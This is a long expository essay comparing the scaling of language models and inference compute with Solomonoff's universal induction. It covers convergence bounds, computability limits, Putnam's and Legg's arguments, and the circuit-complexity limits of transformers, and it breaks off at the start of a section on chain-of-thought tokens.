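# Do larger models and more inference compute approach universal induction?

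## Universal induction, and what is being scaled

Ray Solomonoff proposed Solomonoff induction in 1964 as a mathematical ideal of prediction. It takes a sequence of symbols, considers every computer program that could have produced them, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. It is also called universal induction because it includes every explanation that a computer could run. No real machine can carry it out, but it has guarantees that no practical method can match.

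Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, also predict the next symbol of a sequence. They have become better at this as developers made them larger, and better at hard problems as developers gave them more time to compute before answering. Some researchers see this as progress towards Solomonoff's ideal. Others think the models are improving at something more limited. To judge between these views, we need to know what the ideal is, what it guarantees, and what developers are scaling.

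### Programs as hypotheses

At each step of a prediction task, a predictor assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. The actual symbol is then revealed and the prediction is scored, usually by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave that symbol. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. The losses are added up over the sequence. A predictor's regret relative to another is the extra log loss it accumulates.

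The process that generates the sequence, which may be random, is the environment. Solomonoff's hypotheses about it are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer. Imagine feeding such a machine with coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program p, of length ℓ(p) bits, is 2^−ℓ(p), so each extra bit of length halves it. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with the string x:

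M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The predicted probability that symbol a follows the string x is M(xa)/M(x). This is the share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with x that belongs to those that print a next.

For example, suppose the string so far is 0101 and only four programs matter. Their lengths are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output after 0101 |
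|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 8/256 | 0101… |
| B: print 0101, then 1s forever | 7 bits | 2/256 | 1111… |
| C: repeat 01011 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1010… |
| D: print 0101, then 0s forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0000… |

All four fit the data, and their weights add up to 12/256. Programs A and D print 0 next and hold 9/256 of that, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 3/4. If a 0 comes, B and C drop out. A then holds 8/9 of the remaining weight, so the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 8/9. If a 1 comes instead, the predictor loses two bits, A and D drop out, and B has twice the weight of C. The weights never change, and programs leave the sum only when the data contradict them. In the full calculation, infinitely many longer programs also fit, so the probabilities approach certainty without reaching it.

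### Dominance and the convergence bound

Program A alone contributes 2^−5 to M(x) for every string x that it prints. So if A is the true source, M gives the data a probability of at least 2^−5, and the total log loss is at most 5 bits, however long the sequence is.

Every weighted mixture has this property, called dominance. If a component has weight w, the mixture's probability for any string is at least w times that component's probability. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's regret relative to that component is at most log2(1/w) bits. Sterkenburg (2026) proves dominance in one line in *Solomonoff Induction*. The guarantee holds for each individual sequence, without assuming that any component of the mixture generated the data.

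Dominance also limits the number of mistakes. If the shortest program for a deterministic environment has 1,000 bits, M's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. M loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The bound doesn't determine when these mistakes occur. A short program can print zeros for a billion steps and then change its rule, and M will mispredict the next symbol.

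For environments that involve chance, the relevant quantity is the distance between M's probabilities and the true ones. Write μ for the environment and K(μ) for its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. At each step, take the difference between M's probability and μ's probability for each possible symbol, square it, and add the squares. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, in the form that Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give it, bounds the expected total over all steps:

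Σ over steps t of E[ Σ over symbols a of (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The proof starts from the weight of μ in the mixture, which is about 2^−K(μ). By dominance, the total expected regret against μ is therefore at most about K(μ) bits. The expected squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times the expected regret at that step, so summing over steps bounds the total expected squared error by about K(μ) ln 2. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) states the bound with an added constant, which does not grow with the sequence.

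If the shortest program for an environment is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error is at most about 693, however long the sequence runs. The average is therefore below 0.0007 per symbol over a million symbols, and below 0.0000007 over a billion. The bound is much weaker for complicated environments. If the shortest program takes ten megabytes, the bound allows a total error of about 55 million, so a predictor could perform poorly for a very long time without violating it.

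A second weakness is that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine shifts K(μ) by at most a constant, but that constant can be large. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. Each universal machine has its own Solomonoff prior, and the theorem applies equally to all of them.

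### The truncated prior

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to train neural networks on samples from M, but faced what they call three infinities: there are infinitely many programs, a program may run forever, and its output may never end. Their truncated Solomonoff prior therefore admits only programs of at most L bits, stops each after s steps, and ignores output beyond n symbols. The sum is otherwise the same, with weight 2^−ℓ(p) for each program p that still qualifies. A computer can evaluate it given enough time, and it approaches M from below as L, s and n all grow without limit.

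The limit on length removes complicated rules, and the limit on running time removes rules that are slow to execute, even very short ones. For example, a short program that runs for a trillion steps before it prints its first symbol has a high weight in M but no weight in a truncated prior with s set at a billion. The limit on output removes no programs, but it leaves the predictor without a forecast past symbol n.

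The four-program example shows how truncation affects prediction. Setting L at 7 bits removes programs C and D, but raises the probability of a 0 after 0101 only from 3/4 to 4/5. If C is the true source, however, the next symbols are 1 and then 0. After the 1, only B remains consistent with the data, and B prints 1s forever, so the truncated predictor gives the 0 a probability of zero and suffers an infinite log loss. A real truncated prior would usually retain other short programs that reduce the loss. Still, the dominance guarantee doesn't cover programs that the limits exclude from the mixture.

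The truncated prior is the clearest example of a bounded class, the set of hypotheses that a predictor can represent and run within fixed limits of size, time and memory. It is also the strongest case for the idea that more resources bring a predictor closer to M, because raising any of the three limits never removes a hypothesis or changes the weights of those already included. It is far less clear whether anything similar holds for neural networks.

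### What developers scale

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and in each layer every position gathers information from earlier positions and transforms it. The stack outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again. The model can take in only a fixed maximum amount of text at once, called its context window.

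The network's parameters are the numbers that determine what each layer does, and large models have billions of them or more. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the average log loss on a large body of text. The theory above uses the same loss, which is the main reason people compare language models with Solomonoff induction. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed while people use the model.

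Developers increase three things. The first is the number of parameters, which they usually increase together with the amount of training data and training computation. A larger network can store more and do a more complex calculation in each pass through its layers.

Another is the length of reasoning. A model can write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each intermediate token takes one more pass through the same network, with the same parameters, and later passes can read the tokens already written. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore runs 10,000 more passes than one that answers at once, and it can use those tokens to store partial results.

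The last is the number of candidates. The developer has the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The developer then keeps the most frequent answer, one that passes an independent check such as a software test, or the one that a second model scores highest. Inference compute is the computation used after training for longer reasoning or more candidates.

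*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* gives a formula that helps distinguish these. If a solution takes T steps to write out and the model has probability 2^−ℓ of finding it in any one attempt, a search takes time on the order of 2^ℓ × T. With T at 1,000 steps and ℓ at 10 bits, that is about a million steps. Halving T halves the search time, and so does training that lowers ℓ by one bit. Lowering ℓ by all ten bits would reduce the search to a single attempt. Better parameters and more candidates can therefore substitute for each other to some degree.

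These quantities can be compared with the limits of the truncated prior: parameters with program length L, reasoning with running time s, and the context window with output length n. Reasoning matches running time fairly well, since extra tokens add steps of computation, but parameters match program length only loosely. Raising L adds every program of the new length, each at its prescribed weight, whereas adding parameters enlarges the range of calculations the network could perform, and training then settles on one setting of those parameters. Nothing in training ensures that all programs up to a given length are represented, or that shorter ones get more weight. The number of candidates matches none of the limits. M averages over all the explanations that fit, while a search over candidates keeps a single answer and discards the rest, which can be very useful for solving a problem without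 giving a better estimate of the probabilities.

### Three claims and two positions

Discussions of scale and universal induction tend to conflate three claims: that performance improves with scale, that the predictor converges to M, and that M is a useful model of the predictor at the sizes people build.

Improved performance means lower log loss or more problems solved. This claim is the easiest to test, but testing it does little to settle the others, because a predictor can keep improving within a narrow class of hypotheses.

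Convergence is a much stronger claim. It requires a fixed universal machine and a gap to the corresponding M that shrinks towards zero as resources grow. One argument for it is that if the training sequences come from a mixture of environments, the predictor with the lowest possible average log loss is that mixture itself. So if the sequences come from random programs on a universal machine, the best possible network is M, or a truncated version of it. Grau-Moya and colleagues rely on this argument but acknowledge that it makes two unrealistic assumptions: that the network can represent the mixture, and that training finds the right parameters. Developers also train language models on human text rather than on the output of random programs, so it is unclear which mixture their networks are approaching.

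A predictor can be very close to optimal on average and still make large errors in particular environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose average log loss exceeds the best possible by at most η bits. Its extra squared error, averaged over environments according to the prior, is at most η ln 2. In a single environment of complexity K(μ), however, the error can be on the order of η × 2^K(μ).

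The construction behind this result is easy to follow with numbers in it. Take a deterministic environment of about 20 bits, whose opening stretch has a probability of about one in a million under M. Now spoil the predictor: after exactly that opening, replace its next 10,000 predictions with coin flips. Someone who draws sequences from M reaches the opening about once in a million tries, so the average loss rises by no more than about 0.01 bits. Inside the environment itself the opening always occurs, and each spoilt prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 5,000. The exact M would have stayed below about 14. (That the argument can be checked by hand is welcome, since Li and Teng report that they used AI tools to draft their proofs, which they then checked and revised.)

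The result concerns the worst predictor within the tolerance, and it does not show that training produces networks that fail in this way. It does show that a predictor with nearly optimal average loss need not be close to M everywhere. The environments where the gap could be large have low prior weight, and an average over typical data hardly samples them.

M can be a useful model without convergence, just as frictionless planes are useful in physics. Young and Witbrock (2024) take roughly this view in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, treating an unbounded solution as a standard for describing real predictors and the departures from it as what needs explaining. They also list rival models that may fit better, including a Solomonoff inductor with limited memory and a mixture of machines simpler than Turing machines, such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed,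 finite memory.

Sterkenburg doubts that it is informative to say transformers approximate Solomonoff induction. He points out that for any computable predictor, even a rule that always predicts 0, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits under which the predictor counts as such an approximation. This is a strong objection to the bare claim about transformers, but a weaker one when someone specifies the machine and limits in advance and then derives predictions that could fail.

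Young raises a different difficulty, which is that Solomonoff induction has no training stage. It starts from the prior and predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model has already been trained on a vast collection of other texts before it processes a new one. Joining the training texts into one long prefix for M does not fully fix the comparison, because the order of the texts can itself carry information. Anyone who uses M to model a language model therefore has to specify what corresponds to training.

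*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) defends the view that larger networks trained on more varied data approach an unbounded universal predictor without ever reaching it. Sterkenburg's argument supports a different view, that scale improves a predictor within a bounded class. That class has its own prior over hypotheses, which need not resemble M however large the network is.

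Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, take the second position furthest. They argue that more computation improves the fit within a fixed training objective but does not change the principle of induction. This seems right about the objective alone, because minimising log loss reproduces whatever mixture the data came from, and the loss itself does not favour short programs. But the training data and the architecture could still favour them, and Zenil and colleagues allow that a network may learn program-like procedures internally.

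Both camps accept that every finite predictor falls short of M. They disagree about whether the shortfall keeps shrinking in environments unlike the training data, and whether the hypotheses a network learns easily are the ones with short programs.

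## What no finite amount of compute can supply

The Solomonoff prior M gives every string a definite probability, and a computer can produce estimates that rise towards it. More compute never moves an estimate further from M, but no computation can show how far the estimate still has to rise. A predictor needs the probabilities of the next symbol, which are even harder to compute.

### Approaching M from below

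*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate M(x) from below. A computer runs all programs in parallel, starting with a few and gradually adding more. Whenever a program p finishes printing the string x, the computer adds 2^−ℓ(p) to a running total. The total never falls, and every program that prints x does so after finitely many steps, so the total tends to M(x). A function that a computer can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. The truncated prior is the running total at a finite stage of this process.

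The trouble lies with the programs that have not printed x yet. A 10-bit program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may print x at the next one, which adds 1/1024 to the total, or it may run forever and add nothing. No general method can tell which will happen. Approximating M(x) from above, by starting at 1 and subtracting the weight of every program that has printed something incompatible with x, generally fails too. The estimate falls but generally stays above M(x), because some programs never print enough symbols to match or contradict x, so their weight is never subtracted.

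A developer also cannot work out in advance how much computation would be enough, because any computable schedule of running times is too short for some strings. If a computable rule gave a sufficient running time for every string and every desired accuracy, M would be computable, which Putnam's argument below rules out.

Prediction requires the fraction M(xa)/M(x), and the estimates of its numerator and denominator are both still rising, so the estimated fraction can move up or down. In the earlier example of four invented programs that fit the string 0101, the true probability that 0 comes next is 3/4. If program A finishes first, the estimate is 1. Program B, which prints a 1 next, then lowers it to 0.8, D raises it to about 0.82, and C lowers it to 0.75. D moved the estimate further from the true value, but someone watching only the estimates couldn't tell whether each one was better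 than the last.

A quantity like this is limit computable, which means a computer can produce estimates that converge to it, without any guarantee that each improves on the last. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

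Leike and Hutter also proved that no method can approach M's next-symbol probabilities from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof by contradiction. If such a method existed, a program could use it to find a run of 1s after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The program would write that run, add a 0, and repeat this forever. It would always find the next run, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable, so M's probability of another 1 eventually passes 1/2, and the method's rising estimates would show this after finitely many steps. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 infinitely often. By the convergence theorem, this can't happen for a computable sequence, so the method can't exist.

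Attempts to fix M don't make it easier to compute. Because some programs stop printing, M's next-symbol probabilities can add up to less than 1, so Solomonoff proposed rescaling them. Leike and Hutter show that the rescaled prior is only limit computable, even for whole strings. They also consider a version that leaves out every program whose output ends. For some universal machines, that version isn't even limit computable, so no sequence of computed estimates converges to it.

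Sterkenburg considers how one could use a limit-computable predictor in practice. Predictions have deadlines, so someone has to decide when to stop refining an estimate and accept it. If a computable rule makes that decision, the rule and the estimates together form an ordinary computable predictor. If no computable rule could make it, we cannot use the predictor.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

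In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam identified a weakness in every ordinary computable predictor. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by formula how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between two demands on a predictor. It should be computable, and it should eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning that its probability for the correct next symbol rises above 1/2 and stays there.

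For any computable predictor, there is an infinite computable sequence on which it does no better than coin flips. To generate each symbol of the sequence, we run the predictor on the symbols so far and compute the probability it gives to a 1 coming next. If that probability exceeds 1/2, we write a 0, and otherwise we write a 1. The predictor never gives the actual symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol. The sequence is computable because its program is the predictor plus a few lines that invert each prediction.

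For example, Laplace's rule of succession, a classical predictor, gives the next symbol a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1 after n symbols, k of which were 1s.

| Symbols so far | Probability of a 1 | Symbol written | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 101010…, an obvious pattern. A predictor that also detects alternation can predict this sequence, but the construction then produces a different one that defeats the improved predictor, and it can do the same after every further improvement.

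The construction fails against M only because no computer can carry it out on M. If M were computable, some program of, say, 1,000 bits would generate the defeating sequence, and by dominance M would always give the symbols so far a probability of at least 2^−1000. But the construction keeps the probability of the first t symbols at or below 2^−t, which contradicts that minimum at symbol 1,001. Leike and Hutter use this argument to prove that M is not computable.

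A predictor can't get around the problem by growing according to a fixed plan. Suppose a developer follows such a plan to raise the limits of a truncated prior every day. The plan and all the predictors it produces together make up a single computable predictor, so the construction applies to it too.

Putnam thought that science does better, because scientists consider the hypotheses people have proposed in order and accept the first that fits the past data. This method finds any computable pattern as long as somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that the comparison is unfair, since any specific version of Putnam's method is in the same position as a specific Bayesian predictor. This seems right, because if a fixed procedure supplies the proposals, the construction defeats Putnam's method too, and if new proposals come from outside, a Bayesian predictor could incorporate them just as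 well.

The sequence that defeats a language model is unlike ordinary text. It would consist of a less likely token at every step, and generating it would require running the whole model for each token. If the model sees only a fixed window of recent text, the sequence must eventually repeat itself, though the period could be astronomically long, because each token depends only on the contents of the window, and these have finitely many possibilities. Putnam's argument establishes that every computable predictor misses some pattern, but it doesn't measure how complicated the missed patterns are.

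### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Legg supplied that measure in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors output a single next symbol and have unlimited time, memory and data. He says a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. These conditions remove every obstacle that more hardware could overcome.

The program for the defeating sequence is the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Now suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Its defeating sequence can't be among them, so that sequence has a complexity above n, and p must be almost as complex:

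K(p) ≥ n − c, where c is a constant that depends on neither n nor p.

Legg also shows that this much complexity is nearly enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, and suppose the predictor has h built in. To predict the symbol after the first k, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols. It then picks one whose first k symbols match the data and predicts that program's next symbol. With enough data, only the programs that print forever get that far, and those that still match the data all give the correct next symbol. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits. Those bits let the predictor determine when to stop waiting, which it could not work out by running programs for any length of time.

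Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in zeros, however complicated its opening. Legg's bound applies to predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

More parameters raise the limit that the bound sets on what a neural network can learn, but a high parameter count is no evidence that the network reaches that limit. A network with 70 billion 16-bit parameters holds about 1.1 trillion bits, so it can't learn every sequence up to a complexity much above that. Learning every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits takes only roughly the information in 64 such parameters, plus some fixed code, yet far larger networks come nowhere near doing it.

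Complexity also differs from size. K(p) is the length of the shortest program that produces the predictor, and for a network from a reproducible training run, one such program is the training code together with the data and the random seed. Suppose that 100 kilobytes of code generate all the training sequences and also train the network. Then the network's complexity is at most about 800,000 bits, whether it has a million parameters or a trillion. Making it larger or training it for longer adds only the few bits it takes to write down the new settings. Computation alone therefore can't meet Legg's requirement for large n. The additional information has to come from somewhere else, such as new data. (Truly random initial weights would raise the complexity too, but they would contain the number h only by an absurd stroke of luck.)

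A simple predictor is enough, however, for sequences that take little compute to generate. Legg describes one small, fixed predictor that learns every sequence for which some program reaches the n-th symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for all n beyond some point. After n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. Of the programs whose output matches the data and continues past it, it takes the first in a fixed order and predicts that program's next symbol. A small predictor would still be enough if the limit were 2^(2^n) steps, or any other computable function, instead of 2^n. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore impossible to compute in practice.

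This makes the theorem matter much less for ordinary data, which presumably come from processes that need far less computation. The small predictor is still unusable, because at symbol n it has to run about 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each, which is 4.4 trillion steps at symbol 20 and 5 × 10^30 at symbol 50. If a source's shortest program has 1,000 bits, the predictor doesn't run that program before symbol 1,000. If large networks have an advantage over this predictor, it is in speed and in how few symbols they need, since in the limit the small predictor already learns everything that takes little computation. Legg suggests that a more informative theory would limit the resources of both the predictor and the source, and would also account for how fast the predictor learns.

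Legg also shows that for any consistent formal system, there is some m such that for every n above m, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even when this is true. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor. That program would need only a fixed amount of code and about log2 n bits to specify n, yet the predictor it printed would have complexity of about n. For reasonable choices of formal system and machine, Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000. Success on tests could still suggest that a predictor learns all these sequences, but no proof in the system could confirm it.

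### Approximations that never agree

Critics of Solomonoff induction complain that its prior, M, depends on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders answer the first complaint by pointing out that if a computable process generates the data, all versions of M converge to the same predictions with probability one as data accumulate. They answer the second by pointing out that computable approximations to M exist. Sterkenburg relates a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023, which is that a defender can't use both answers together because two computable approximations need not converge to each other.

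Different versions of M converge because each gives positive weight to every computable source. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can do this, and two approximations may leave out different sources. Suppose a computable sequence z takes too long for one approximation to compute but not for another. The predictor that can compute z gives it a weight of 1/1000 and gives the rest to pure coin flips. The other contains only coin flips. If z occurs, the first predictor's weight on z passes 1/2 at the tenth symbol and 99.9% at the twentieth, while the other gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 forever, so their disagreement grows with more data.

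A defender can reasonably reply that if two approximations both give the true source positive weight, dominance makes both converge to its probabilities, and therefore to each other. They can disagree permanently only if at least one of them leaves out the source, and with generous limits on program length and running time, neither will leave out anything short and fast. Also, for a fixed universal machine and a fixed finite text, every approximation that works through all the programs tends to the same M as the limits grow.

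This largely answers the practical worry, but the two approximations agree because of the hypotheses they share, not because of universality, which neither has. Developers who start from different universal machines still approach different probabilities for the same finite text, so there is no single ideal to approach. Sterkenburg goes further and thinks the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Any reason to prefer one approximation over another has to come from an argument for a particular bias.

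### One bit away from the universal mixture

Suppose a network came extremely close to one particular universal mixture, so that its total log loss, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture, exceeded the minimum by only η = 1 bit, however long the sequences were. Li and Teng calculate how much of the mixture's guarantee would still hold for this network in a single environment.

The construction described earlier spoils the predictions that follow a rare opening which one environment always produces. If the opening has probability q under the mixture, each spoilt prediction raises the average loss by at most q bits, so a tolerance of η bits allows η/q of them. For an environment of complexity K = 20 whose opening has probability 2^−20, a tolerance of one bit allows coin flips to replace 1,048,576 predictions. This adds 524,288 to the squared error in that environment, while the exact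 mixture's total is at most about 14.

Li and Teng construct such an environment by taking an arbitrary string that no program can compress much, such as a long random password, and following it with zeros forever. The mixture gives the string a probability close to the environment's weight, and there are infinitely many environments of this kind. The total squared error also has an upper bound of the same order. For an environment with a weight of 2^−20 and η = 1, Li and Teng's bounds keep it below about 733,000.

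Such an error is compatible with the limit of η ln 2, here 0.69, on the excess averaged over the prior. An error of 524,288 in an environment with a weight of 2^−20, about a millionth, contributes exactly 0.5 to that average, which is most of the permitted excess.

Most uses of a predictor fall between these cases, since people rarely want predictions for environments in exactly the proportions of the training mixture, or for just one environment. Let C be the largest factor by which the new proportions raise any environment's weight. Li and Teng prove that the average squared error then exceeds that of the best predictor for the new proportions by at most

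ln 2 × (√(log2 C) + √(Cη))².

| Factor C | Largest excess for η = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 838 |
| 2^20 | about 733,000 |

The formula suggests that training more on rare but important tasks would lower their bound. If a developer gives a family of tasks a tenth of the training sequences, C is at most 10 for that family, and the bound is 17 however rare the family was originally, provided the same level of η holds for the new training mixture. The same applies to fine-tuning. If nine tenths of the sequences come from new tasks and one tenth from old ones, the bound is about 1.4 for the new tasks and 17 for the old.

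Changing the universal machine also changes the proportions. If the two machines' program lengths differ by at most c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. A difference of ten bits is enough to reach the last row of the table, and a translator between two real programming languages would take far more. A network within one bit of one machine's mixture therefore has almost no guarantee relative to another's, which quantifies the problem of multiple destinations.

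The worst case depends partly on the training objective. Li and Teng show that minimising the average of the squared total log loss, instead of the average total log loss, replaces the term η/w with its square root, where w is the environment's weight. For η = 1 and K = 20, that reduces the term from about a million to about 1,000, up to constant factors and a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because η here measures the excess in the squared objective.

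### Ordinary data

Applying these bounds to an actual language model requires a value for η, which is a total over a whole sequence. Even an excess of 0.01 bits per token makes η = 10 over a text of 1,000 tokens. Nobody can measure η reliably for the universal mixture, because nobody can compute the minimum loss with a known error.

The theorems for a general mixture hold for any countable collection of environments with positive weights, including the mixture that best describes human text. Applied to that mixture, they concern subjects and tasks that are rare in the training data, so the environments at risk need not be exotic programs. This is probably the most useful reading for existing models, although it no longer connects the theorems to the universal mixture M.

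Li and Teng also consider training on a finite number of sequences. As that number grows, the chance that the excess loss is noticeably higher than the architecture and optimiser impose shrinks exponentially. The rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely possible sequence. For binary strings of 100 symbols, that probability is at most 2^−100 under the universal mixture, so the proof guarantees nothing until there are around 10^60 training sequences. Real networks may well need far fewer. The proof also assumes that test sequences are as long as the training sequences, and Li and Teng leave longer ones as an open problem.

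The impossibility results also don't settle the cases that matter most in practice. For example, a source might have a 50-bit program that prints each symbol in a thousand steps. Putnam's and Legg's arguments don't rule out a computable predictor that learns this source after a few dozen mistakes, but they don't guarantee that a given network will ever learn it. That depends on whether the network can carry out the thousand steps and whether training leads it to do so.

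## How size and reasoning length change what a transformer can compute

To run a program that takes a thousand steps per symbol, a transformer has to carry out those steps in order, each using the result of the one before. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, typically a few dozen to about a hundred. Widening the layers lets the model do more work in each one but doesn't add more sequential steps, while each intermediate token it generates adds another pass through all the layers. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, makes this difference precise.

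### Four classes of problem

A complexity class groups problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What solves its problems |
|---|---|
| TC0 | circuits of fixed depth with polynomially many gates |
| NC1 | circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n |
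| L | a Turing machine with working memory proportional to log n |
| P | a Turing machine that takes polynomially many steps |

A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The gates of a TC0 circuit can have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Informally, TC0 contains the problems, such as multiplication and sorting, that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. NC1 allows more rounds as the input gets longer. A machine for a problem in L has enough memory to store a few positions in its input, but not enough to copy the input.

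Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describes whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

### Answering in one pass

A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without writing intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC0. The usual proof, which Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, replaces each part of the network with a circuit of fixed depth. Each layer takes weighted averages of numbers from different positions, then applies a small calculation at each position. Fixed-depth circuits can do both, although the averaging needs majority gates. Joining the circuits for all the layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth still doesn't depend on input length.

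The proof assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits, which is enough to count positions. With a constant number of bits, the network can compute only functions in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Such a network can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the bound still holds if the width grows as any polynomial in n, because the extra width only adds gates side by side. Faster growth could escape the bound, but mostly by storing answers. A table covering every binary input of 100 symbols would need 2^100 entries.

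### Composing permutations

Tracking the order of five objects is a standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0. The objects start in the order ABCDE, a list of instructions rearranges them step by step, and the task is to give the final order.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| swap positions 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| move the first object to the end | ACDEB |
| swap positions 2 and 4 | AEDCB |
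| reverse the last three objects | AEBCD |
| move the first object to the end | EBCDA |

A transformer that writes down the right-hand column only has to perform one rearrangement at a time. It looks up the last order it wrote, finds the next instruction, and applies it. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible instructions, so this step has 14,400 cases, however long the list of instructions is.

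In a single pass, the network can't write down the order after one instruction before it processes the next. But it can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, turning each pair into one rearrangement, then combine the results the same way, and so on. The first round reduces 1,024 instructions to 512, the second to 256, and the tenth to one. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few.

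Some similar problems have a shortcut. A network can add a long list of numbers modulo 7 by counting how often each number occurs, because their order doesn't matter. A shortcut is unlikely for permutations of five objects. Barrington proved in 1986 that shallow circuits can convert every problem in NC1 into a list of such permutations. If a fixed-depth transformer could handle lists of every length in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class.

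Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the running order learned the task well. Li and colleagues also trained models to output the same intermediate orders without feeding them back as input, and these models didn't solve the task well. The benefit therefore seems to come from reusing the written results, not just from the extra information they provide during training.

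### More layers

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that pairwise combination works in a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n. Their method covers every task a finite-state automaton can do, including the permutation task, which needs 120 states. A similar method determines whether a path connects two points in a graph by finding which points lie within one step of each other, then two, four, eight and so on. Logarithmic depth probably isn't enough for every problem in P. For example, these transformers couldn't evaluate arbitrary logic circuits unless circuits of very low depth can solve every problem in P, which few researchers expect.

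These are statements about growth, but a deployed model has a fixed depth and a largest possible input, so the TC0 bound doesn't determine whether it succeeds at any given size. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for automata needs 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 32 layers suffice for inputs of up to 64 symbols and 80 layers for up to 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.) For graphs, they calculate that 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion points, and they describe such limits as practically unbounded. But the graph construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 10^28 for a graph of that size. Even a 128-point graph, which takes 32 layers, needs 2.1 million blank tokens.

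They also trained transformers on a version of the permutation task with the 60 even permutations, using 100 million sequences. For each network size, they recorded the longest list on which the best training run was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, whereas doubling the width added about seven permutations to the list. Extending both fitted lines suggests that a list of 100 permutations would need about 16 layers at the width used for the depth series, or a width of about 840,000 at six layers. The width estimate is only a rough illustration because it is far beyond the widths they tested.

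### More tokens

With a chain of thought, what a fixed-depth transformer can compute depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input.

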